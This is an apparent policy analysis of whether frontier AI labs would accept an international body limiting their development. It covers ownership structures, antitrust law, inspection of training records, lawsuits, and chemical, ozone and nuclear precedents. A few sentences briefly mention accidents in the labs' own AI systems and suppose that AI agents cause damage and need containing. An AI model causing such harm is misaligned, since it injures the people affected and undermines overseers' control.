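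The plan also puts little pressure on the United States, where most of the frontier labs are. Nvidia is American, so no other country can withhold its chip designs. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML makes essential equipment, so Taiwan and the Netherlands could in principle refuse to supply American companies until Washington certified its own rules. They are unlikely to do so, because they depend on American technology, and Taiwan also relies on American military support. Allies can resist in smaller ways. The National reports Dutch opposition to a new measure, supported by Amodei, to curb China's access to chips. The exporting countries would therefore have to agree among themselves before they could put pressure on other countries.

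The US government could itself pressure labs to join. In June it used export law to decide who could use an American model. If courts accept that power, a future administration could license foreign sales only for models that an international agency had tested, and a lab that refused the tests would lose its customers abroad. Belfield expected institutions like the one he proposed to take years or decades to build, but Anthropic received Lutnick's letter three days after it released the models.

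## Limits set by owners, trade secrets and competition law

Even if the American government let the labs join an international body, their managers would still have to answer to owners and protect trade secrets. Both can discourage them from joining, but neither forbids it. Competition law is a stricter limit, because it can make it illegal for rivals to agree among themselves to slow down. It does not stop them from obeying a government that orders them all to slow down.

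### What the owners can prevent

Alphabet, which owns Google, and Meta are ordinary corporations, whose directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders. The directors still have considerable discretion, because courts in Delaware, the legal home of most of the labs, rarely overrule a decision made in good faith, with adequate information and without a personal interest. Alphabet's board could slow Google DeepMind down if it believed that an accident would cost shareholders more than a delay. The decision would be harder to defend in court if the board announced that it was giving up shareholders' money for the good of humanity. In 2010 a Delaware court refused to let the founders of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, use a takeover defence to protect their community-minded approach from a minority shareholder.

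Directors can also be sued for neglecting safety. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The shareholder alleged that the board had no system to monitor food safety.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company have more freedom, because both are public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a public benefit named in the company's charter. Anthropic's is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The law lets directors strike this balance themselves, so they can defend obeying an order to stop, even one that costs the company a lot of money, but they can also defend resisting it. Only shareholders can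 sue to enforce the balance, and in a listed company they must hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of its directors. It could choose people who favour an international body, but it has no direct power over training runs. *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (The Legal 500, 2026), a deal lawyer's comparison of seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, reports that a later draft added a single share that gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the shareholders' vote. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If Anthropic refuses to join, it will be hard to blame its new shareholders, because Amodei and his co-founders can outvote them.

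The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's operating company and can remove them. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general let it proceed on the condition that directors consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' returns, on questions of safety and security. The Foundation's safety committee also kept the power to stop a release. Formally, OpenAI's directors have even less excuse than Anthropic's to cite investors as a constraint, but the Foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, so the Foundation is not much of an outside check.

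Google DeepMind is a unit of Alphabet, so its leaders can't make a binding promise unless Alphabet adopts it. DeepMind negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, The Wall Street Journal reported. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg decides whether to make such a promise, although a lawsuit in Delaware in late October challenged a change to the company's shares that would preserve his control.

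### What Anthropic told investors about slowing down

Anthropic warned in its public prospectus, filed on 26 October, that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that an earlier draft devoted 80 of its 261 pages to risks.

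Anthropic was more guarded about what it would do in response. It told investors that its precautions might slow its models' progress while less careful rivals moved ahead, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic accepts embedded evaluators but wants any wider slowdown to cover the whole industry. He notes that the company's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if this fails. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and what it would give up for safety.

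This warning is much weaker than saying plainly that Anthropic might stop developing its main product. The length of the risk section is also weak evidence of sincerity, because listing a risk makes a company harder to sue if the risk comes true. But the warning also gives Anthropic more freedom later, because shareholders who read that safety measures could put the company behind its rivals can hardly claim they were deceived if that happens.

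Anthropic's finances show what a slowdown might cost a lab. More than 80% of its revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Since late 2025 it has also committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at the pace of early 2026, and it must pay this whatever happens to its business. If Anthropic alone released nothing for six months, many customers could move to newer models elsewhere while it still owed those payments. If every lab did the same, customers would have no newer models to move to, and Anthropic might lose little. The freeze would have to include developers of open models, though, because those models are only about four months behind, according to an estimate by the research group Epoch AI cited by Yeni Safak.

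OpenAI's investors have no comparable document. The company filed confidentially to go public in June, but Altman called doing so this year "ill-advised", and OpenAI plans to wait until 2027. Its prospectus will be worth comparing with Pachocki's promise to hold off on further scaling, alone if necessary.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis of Amodei's September plan by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that a court could judge an agreement under the rule of reason, weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. Or the court could treat it as illegal in itself, as courts do with agreements between competitors whose only purpose is to fix prices or restrict output. In that case, a safety argument would probably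 fail. A joint promise to slow development looks a lot like a restriction on output. Labs that research safety together while each sets its own timetable are in a much stronger legal position.

The National Society of Professional Engineers had banned its members from bidding against each other on price because it feared that cheap engineering would be dangerous. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this safety argument, holding that the society could not defend the ban by arguing that competition itself was harmful. The labs' case for pacing, that competition pushes everyone to move too fast, is similar enough that it could fail for the same reason.

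Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that limit "technical development". It exempts some agreements that promote progress, provided that consumers share the benefit, the restrictions are indispensable and real competition remains. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, even though the companies had not fixed any prices. But the Commission had no objection to some of their work on common technical standards, so a shared safety standard for AI would not necessarily be unlawful.

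The table roughly estimates the antitrust risk in the United States, based mainly on Holland & Knight's analysis and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*.

| What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each lab slows down by its own decision | Low |
| Labs warn each other about attacks and flaws | Low, if they leave out prices, costs and business plans |
| Labs follow safety standards from an outside body | Moderate, and higher if the standards shut out competitors |
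| Labs agree with each other on the pace of development | High |
| Labs obey a law that slows all of them | Low |

The kind of promise labs favour most, to slow down if their rivals do, is therefore the most legally awkward. It resembles a contractual offer, and a rival that publicly agrees may seem to have accepted it.

Four consumers made this argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company in a federal court in California on 18 September. They allege an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They treat Amodei's September essay as the offer. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and two days later Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. The consumers see these statements as proof that the companies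 knew the antitrust risk and went ahead. They don't claim that the safety fears are fake.

The complaint is not backed by internal documents, and the executives had not publicly agreed on a speed limit or a date. The labs can also point out that their pauses followed accidents in their own systems. Still, the damages could be large because the law triples them. If a jury found that an unlawful slowdown had cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for six months, the loss would be $120 million and the award $360 million. The plaintiffs could collect the full award from any one of the companies.

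*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails tests for dangerous capabilities pauses related work and notifies the others, who pause too until adequate precautions are in place. The pause could depend on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a shared auditor whose clients agree to pause, or a law. Alaga and Schuett found the idea promising but considered antitrust one of the main obstacles. A direct agreement among developers probably carries the most antitrust risk and a law the least. Holland & Knight similarly concluded three years later that existing exemptions offer only partial protection and that the labs need the government's involvement, perhaps including new legislation.

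### Ways around the antitrust problem

The legally safest way is for the government to order the slowdown, because a company that obeys a valid order has not made an agreement with its rivals. Congress could also pass an exemption. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already relaxes antitrust rules for joint research and standard-setting, but it suits labs that do research together better than labs that agree to do less research. The Defense Production Act lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors to meet a threat to national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. A president could try to use it for a slowdown without waiting for Congress.

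Companies can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether it would challenge something they plan to do. The department relaunched these letters on 8 July 2026. Four weeks later it withdrew one it had issued in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*). A letter would help a lab, but the department could change its mind, and consumers and states could still sue.

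AI companies have approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption, according to The Indian Express's *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse. OpenAI's Chris Lehane saw no need for a waiver just to talk about safety, and the officials largely agree. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate such cooperation and offered to meet with any lab that had a concern.

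Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another cited the engineers' case to argue that the agencies should not trade off competition against safety at all.

No American or European authority seems to have cleared a joint slowdown, or published guidance on one, by early December 2026. The closest American precedent is a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyberattacks, but it does not settle whether AI companies may agree on the pace of development. The American antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral's *The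 “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance on AI safety. The EU's antitrust chief has argued that competition between AI companies reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. The White House accord offers little legal protection, because a president's signature on a voluntary agreement does not exempt companies from antitrust law.

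An international body that worked through national law would avoid most antitrust problems, because each lab would be obeying its regulator. Antitrust law is therefore an obstacle to a private slowdown before such a body exists, but it is a poor reason to oppose creating one.

### What inspectors would need to see

To check whether a lab has slowed down, an inspector needs training records, several months of internal test results and some view of how researchers use unreleased models, as well as a finished model to test. Amodei wants embedded evaluators to examine "training pipelines and processes" for this reason.

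Weights are the easier secret to protect because the file is so large. A model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could copy it in about four and a half hours over a connection of one gigabit a second, but would need about six months if the lab capped outgoing traffic at one megabit a second. Inspectors could therefore test a model on the lab's own machines, in a room with no connection faster than that cap, with little risk to the weights.

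A training method may be a single idea that an inspector can remember, so the lab would have to rely on background checks, confidentiality agreements and a rule against inspectors taking jobs with competitors for a year or two. It could also show inspectors less, by keeping its training records and giving them only a cryptographic fingerprint of each day's records, a short code that would no longer match the records if anyone altered them. In a later dispute, the inspectors could demand the originals and check them against the code. This would reveal tampering after the code was issued, but not records that were false from the start.

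Trade secret law lets labs show their secrets to inspectors, and a secret normally keeps its protection when its owner discloses it in confidence. Governments also have reason to be careful with those secrets. In 1984, in a case Monsanto brought over pesticide data, the US Supreme Court held that an agency might owe compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to keep. The need to protect secrets makes joining less attractive to labs, but only an export order like the one of June 2026 would forbid them from admitting foreign inspectors.

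Rival labs could face another antitrust claim if they learned each other's release dates through a shared inspector. Inspectors can also have a conflict of interest if labs pay them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. A firm that earns $200 million a year from a lab has a strong reason not to upset it. Member states could avoid this conflict by paying the inspectors themselves.

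### When warnings become evidence

On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a court in San Francisco to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's AI company from developing or deploying new models. They claim that the companies broke California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with other people's computer systems, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. Their complaint quotes the companies' leaders, including Amodei's estimate of a one in four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech* also quotes Altman as saying in 2015 that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Such statements help the nonprofits argue that the companies knew of the danger.

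Some states want similar orders. Florida has asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and eight other states want to stop it from building self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. OpenAI responded to Florida that rules should apply to the whole industry, which is a fair point. Lawsuits like these could make an international body more attractive to the labs. If the nonprofits won, a judge might halt five American companies and none of their Chinese rivals, which would be worse for the labs than most treaties.

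Joining could help a lab in court, because the lab could cite a successful inspection as evidence of reasonable care. But an unfavourable inspection report would help the other side, so the labs might ask for a rule that keeps such reports out of civil trials, like the American rule for reports by federal air-accident investigators.

Within eight weeks, four companies were named in two lawsuits, one for allegedly agreeing to slow down and the other for failing to stop. Both suits rely on Amodei's public statements. Executives who call for a slowdown now risk having their words used against their companies in court.

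As with any costly signal, this makes such calls more informative only if the expected legal cost is higher for careless labs than for careful ones. If a reputation for responsibility is worth 10 to every lab and a public warning carries an expected legal cost of 4, they will all keep warning. If the cost is 12, they will all stop. Neither outcome shows which labs are careful. Courts could create the necessary difference by giving credit to companies that acted on their own warnings. If courts instead treated every warning as an admission of guilt, they would punish candour and labs would learn to keep quiet.

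AI executives are unlikely to stop warning about the risks entirely, partly because silence might not protect them from lawsuits. The nonprofits sued Meta even though Zuckerberg has dismissed talk of doom. Executives who have warned for years cannot retract what they said, so another warning adds little to the evidence against them. Securities law also gives Anthropic a reason to keep telling investors about serious risks. Lawyers will probably cut vivid estimates like Amodei's one in four first and keep the general language of the prospectus.

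Amodei, at least, has kept calling for limits. On 30 November, 18 days after the nonprofits sued, he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Asking legislators for a limit is much safer under antitrust law than asking rivals for one. His proposal deserves somewhat more weight than his earlier calls because he made it knowing that plaintiffs would read it.

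## How firms in other industries came to accept outside control

Companies in other industries have faced demands that would expose their secrets or limit what they sold. The American chemical industry backed a treaty that let foreign inspectors into its plants, DuPont gave up a profitable chemical, and American nuclear operators created an organisation to inspect one another.

### The chemical weapons treaty

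The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. It also applies to ordinary chemical companies, because many of their products could be made into weapons with little further processing. A solvent used in ballpoint ink, for example, can be turned into mustard gas in one step. Inspectors from an international agency in The Hague visit commercial plants to check that nobody is making such chemicals into weapons.

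The Office of Technology Assessment's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study for the US Congress, recounts that part of the chemical industry lobbied successfully against American ratification of the 1925 ban on using poison gas. Attitudes changed during the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange convinced manufacturers that military work could ruin their image. In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90% of American production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons. Its members no longer made these weapons, so they had no sales to lose. They also wanted to help write the treaty rather than have one forced on them, and they knew that opposing one would look terrible.

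The ban itself therefore cost the companies nothing, but inspections could expose their trade secrets. To find out how serious this risk was, governments and companies held trial inspections. *Procedures Tested for a Chemical Arms Ban* (Lewis, 1989) reports that American officials spent three days in February 1989 at a West Virginia plant that its owner, Akzo, had volunteered. The Soviet Union, Hungary, Sweden, Italy and Brazil held their own trials.

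A later trial, at a Monsanto plant in Louisiana, tested how much a spy on the inspection team could learn. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and whose job was to collect as many secrets as he could. In two and a half days of looking around and reading records, he learned enough to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thought this was probably a worst case, since he had no other duties and the plant's staff watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team.

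The treaty gave companies several ways to protect confidential information. They can cover sensitive equipment and ask inspectors to analyse samples on site, testing only whether the listed chemicals are present. Inspectors sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave the agency, and a country can reject any inspector it distrusts. Industry experts helped to write these procedures. An industry that trusts such procedures may want more inspection than its own government does. In June 1991 the association and its foreign counterparts asked for random inspections of a much wider range of plants, which would have spread the burden more evenly between countries. The US government liked the idea at first, then helped to narrow it because it would have exposed sensitive military sites.

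The treaty also restricts trade in the listed chemicals with countries that stay out, so American companies would have lost foreign customers if the Senate had refused to ratify it. *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention* (Remillard, 1997) gives an industry estimate of perhaps as much as $600 million in lost sales a year. That was only about 1% of the industry's $60 billion in exports. The association had supported a ban since 1978, long before negotiators settled the trade rules, so the rules can't explain its original position. They help explain why it lobbied so hard for ratification in 1997.

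Some opponents suspected a worse commercial motive. Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* linked the association's support to the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries like Iran. In Senate testimony on 15 April 1997, recorded in U.S. Senate's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a Commerce Department official responded that the treaty would not require the United States to relax its export controls on Iran, even if Iran ratified it.

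Smaller companies had a better objection. Dixie Chemical told the senators that an inspector watching one of its reactors would learn the temperatures, catalysts and ingredients it used. Makers of bulk chemicals had less to fear, because anyone could license their methods or read about them, but a speciality manufacturer had little to sell except its know-how. Sterling Chemicals took both sides. Its president wrote to the committee that foreign inspectors with almost unlimited access were "not acceptable", while another Sterling executive signed the association's letter of support, dated the same day.

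The United States ratified the treaty that month but took until October 1998 to pass the law that applied it to companies. More delays followed while government agencies argued over who would do what. According to Smithson's *Still Rudderless*, France, Germany, Italy and China threatened to stop inspections on their own territory until the Americans declared their industrial plants. Inspectors did not visit an American commercial site until May 2000, 22 years after the association first backed a ban.

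Companies found the inspections bearable. In *Experience of U.S. Industry With Chemical Weapons Convention Inspections*, Brock (2000) reported for Congress's audit office that the first seven companies inspected believed they had protected their secrets. They put the cost of an inspection at between $6,000 and $107,000, though each calculated it differently.

### DuPont and the ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and spray cans. In 1974 scientists warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, the largest producer with about a quarter of the world market, promised in 1975 to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed that they were harmful. DuPont would judge that evidence itself. The AI labs' commitments are also conditional, but they depend on the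 conduct of rivals rather than on scientific evidence.

For a decade DuPont judged the evidence against CFCs insufficient. It led the industry's opposition to further controls until 1985 and set up a group for that purpose (Smith 1998). In August 1986 the industry's association, which included DuPont, cautiously endorsed mild international controls, something like a freeze on emissions. In September 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol, which required a 50% cut in CFCs.

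Accounts of DuPont's role in those negotiations conflict. Smith found that the company lobbied between 1986 and 1988 for a quick, binding agreement and for deeper cuts than governments had planned. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, argues that DuPont campaigned against effective controls even after the protocol. But the 1987 testimony that Greenpeace quotes rejected only "unilateral regulation", meaning rules for the United States alone. A company could oppose such rules and still want a treaty that bound its foreign competitors.

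DuPont's last change of position was abrupt. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the company stood by its 1975 promise, but that the evidence did not yet call for dramatic reductions. Three weeks later DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether. The Los Angeles Times article *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers* attributes the decision to new findings by an international team of scientists. The team found that ozone levels had fallen since 1969 by as much as 3% over some densely populated parts of the United States and Europe, and by 5% or more in parts of the Southern Hemisphere.

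Science explains the timing of the announcement well. Grist (2011) also credits science for the industry's endorsement of controls in 1986 and gives no weight to the availability of substitutes. But scientists had been warning about CFCs for 12 years by then, so evidence alone is unlikely to have changed the company's mind.

DuPont may also have accepted controls because it had substitutes to sell. Dialogue Earth reports that the company identified the leading substitute in 1976, patented a way to make it in 1980 and applied for more than 20 patents on alternatives around the time of the protocol. In 1988 the head of its Freon division spoke of "a billion-pound market". But this doesn't easily explain the timing, because DuPont had its first patent six years before it accepted any controls. According to Greenpeace, the company suspended research on alternatives after Ronald Reagan became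 president, because it no longer expected political pressure.

The patents were worth little without regulation because the substitutes cost more than CFCs. Suppose a CFC sold for $1 a kilogram and its substitute for $3. Customers would have no reason to switch, and if DuPont alone withdrew its CFCs, they would buy CFCs from another company. If every country restricted CFCs, customers would need the substitute, and the company with the best patents could gain from the restrictions despite losing its CFC business.

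DuPont also had reason to fear uneven rules. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, while many other countries still allowed them. Another American law could have hurt DuPont but not its foreign rivals. Maxwell (1997) concludes that the company's economic interests, the discovery of the ozone hole and the threat of domestic regulation shaped the treaty together. That seems right, because the ozone hole and the threat of an American law made some control likely, DuPont preferred that it be worldwide, and its patents meant it could afford worldwide control.

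The Montreal Protocol required much less of companies than the chemical weapons treaty did, because governments report how much their industries produce and trade, and no international inspectors enter the factories. It still ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting substances, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018). But CFC production is easier to measure than progress in AI research.

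### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. *Hostages of each other*, Rees's study based on more than 100 interviews, describes an industry whose safety practices had been appalling. The operators formed a joint committee and asked their research institute to find out what had happened and why. That December, following the recommendations of a presidential commission, they established the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

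The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends experienced operators to inspect other companies' plants. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) attributes INPO's influence to harsh, private reviews and the personal involvement of every operator's chief executive. An executive who ran a careless plant had to face other executives whose businesses it could ruin.

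The operators also had a financial stake in each other's safety. The federal Price-Anderson Act requires the owners of all other plants to help pay for the damage from a major accident at one. Private insurance was limited to only $200 million in 1979, so the operators founded a mutual insurer the following year, as Marsh's *5 lessons from the Three Mile Island nuclear accident* recounts. INPO membership is legally voluntary, but Devanney thinks a plant would be nearly impossible to insure without it.

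*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes, however, that the Price-Anderson insurance scheme charges essentially flat rates, whatever the risk at a particular plant. Careful operators therefore needed another way to put pressure on careless ones, and peer review gave them one.

Safer operation was also more profitable. A year after the accident, American reactors ran at about 60% of their capacity. By 2010 the figure had been above 90% for three years. That increase raises a 1,000-megawatt reactor's annual output from about 5.3 to 7.9 million megawatt-hours. INPO was only partly responsible for the improvement. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO's strategy for industry growth* (2026), Place, an INPO executive, gives most of the credit to the operators' staff.

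INPO's private warnings also carried more weight because plant managers knew that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could close a plant. INPO could embarrass a stubborn executive in front of his peers, but it had no power to shut down his reactor. In March 1987 the commission shut down Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO had already criticised the plant but had not got its managers to fix the problems.

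The industry extended peer review to other countries after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. In 1989 operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which now has more than 120 members running over 430 reactors. According to *our history*, one of its four regional centres is in Atlanta and another is in Moscow, so companies from rival powers can belong to the same safety organisation. But no world regulator backs WANO the way the commission backs INPO. Fukushima's operator was a WANO member when the plant's reactors melted down in 2011.

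Solidarity between operators may also fade as newcomers arrive. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that several start-ups are balking at joining. Only one of nine had signed up, according to Developments Today's *Safety concerns grow around nuclear startups*. These companies were not operating at the time of Three Mile Island, and they may see review by older competitors as more of a burden than a protection.

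| | Chemical weapons | CFCs | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Public anger during the Vietnam War; later, Iraq's gas attacks | The ozone hole and the threat of an American law | Three Mile Island, then Chernobyl |
| What the firms gained | A better image, influence over the rules, continued exports | A market for substitutes and the same rules for rivals | Protection from each other's accidents, and plants that ran more |
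| Means of checking | International inspectors | Figures that governments report | Private review by other operators |
| Role of the home state | Proposed a treaty in 1984, but was slow to apply it | Pressed for elimination | Could close plants |
| Time taken | 22 years from the association's support to the first American commercial inspection | 13 years from DuPont's promise to its exit | Nine months for INPO; three years for WANO |

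### How far the comparison with AI holds

Frontier AI resembles these industries in some ways. A few companies do most of the work, an accident could harm people far away, and the labs have had their own shock in the break-in at Hugging Face. If the labs moved as fast as the nuclear operators did, their planned Standards Authority would exist by April 2027, nine months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws on nuclear power and aviation to argue that voluntary bodies can apply the companies' expertise to AI safety. It also makes recommendations to national regulators, which fits INPO's history but not the labs' plan to do without government oversight.

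The labs have less reason than the nuclear operators did to police each other. Most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies, so they could share what they knew without losing customers. If one lab has an accident, its competitors may gain customers, unless the public turns against the whole industry. Reddy looks to the Price-Anderson Act as a model for insuring AI. If a similar law made Anthropic pay for part of the damage caused by OpenAI's agents, Anthropic would want to know how OpenAI contained them. But nuclear operators accepted their share of the risk only with a government backstop, and a similar backstop for the labs could make them less careful.

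The labs also have nothing like DuPont's substitute. They could keep selling their existing models during a slowdown, but Anthropic, at least, depends heavily on new ones. A safer way of building equally capable AI might serve as a substitute if one lab had it and the rules then required everyone to use it, but no lab has such a method ready to sell.

The closest parallel to what chemical companies accepted would be an agreement that stopped AI from helping people make biological weapons. A lab could accept that without giving up much business, just as chemical companies gave up weapons they no longer made. A limit on recursive self-improvement is more like telling a chemical company to stop improving its chemicals.

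It would also be harder to inspect. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends the chemical treaty as a model because it handles harmful activities that look much like legitimate ones. AI poses a similar problem, but a chemical inspector can often answer the main question by testing a sample for a listed substance. An AI inspector has no such test to show whether a lab has slowed its research and would have to see the lab's methods, so a lab resembles Dixie Chemical more than a maker of bulk chemicals.

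Pharmaceutical companies raised similar fears about a proposed inspection system for biological weapons, since a competitor could learn a great deal from a single sample of a product. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, and the biological weapons treaty still has no inspectors. Looking only at the three industries that accepted control therefore makes acceptance seem more likely than it is. The labs could improve on the drug companies' record by copying Monsanto's experiment and holding a mock inspection in which an engineer from outside the team tries to steal a training method.

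Outside controls can also take a long time to establish. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nuclear controls still have significant gaps after decades of work. But governments caused much of the delay over chemical weapons. The companies could arrange a three-day trial inspection while diplomats were still arguing, and INPO did not need a treaty. Voluntary checks inside the labs could start almost immediately, even if an international body with legal powers took years.

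Rivalry between two powers did not prevent the earlier agreements either. The Soviet Union accepted the American plan for chemical inspections in principle in 1987. But the final push came as the Cold War was ending, and Congress had already voted in 1985 to stop making chemical weapons. Washington did not think those weapons would decide its contest with Moscow, whereas many American and Chinese officials think AI might decide the contest between their countries.

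The American government also put pressure on these earlier industries. It proposed the chemical weapons treaty, pressed for the end of CFCs and could shut a reactor, whereas the Trump administration rejects international control of AI. European and state laws, which bind some AI developers more tightly than others, might still move the labs as similar pressure moved DuPont. But DuPont preferred a treaty to uneven rules partly because it expected tougher American ones. If the labs expect the federal government to override state laws and resist European ones, they will have less reason to make the same choice.
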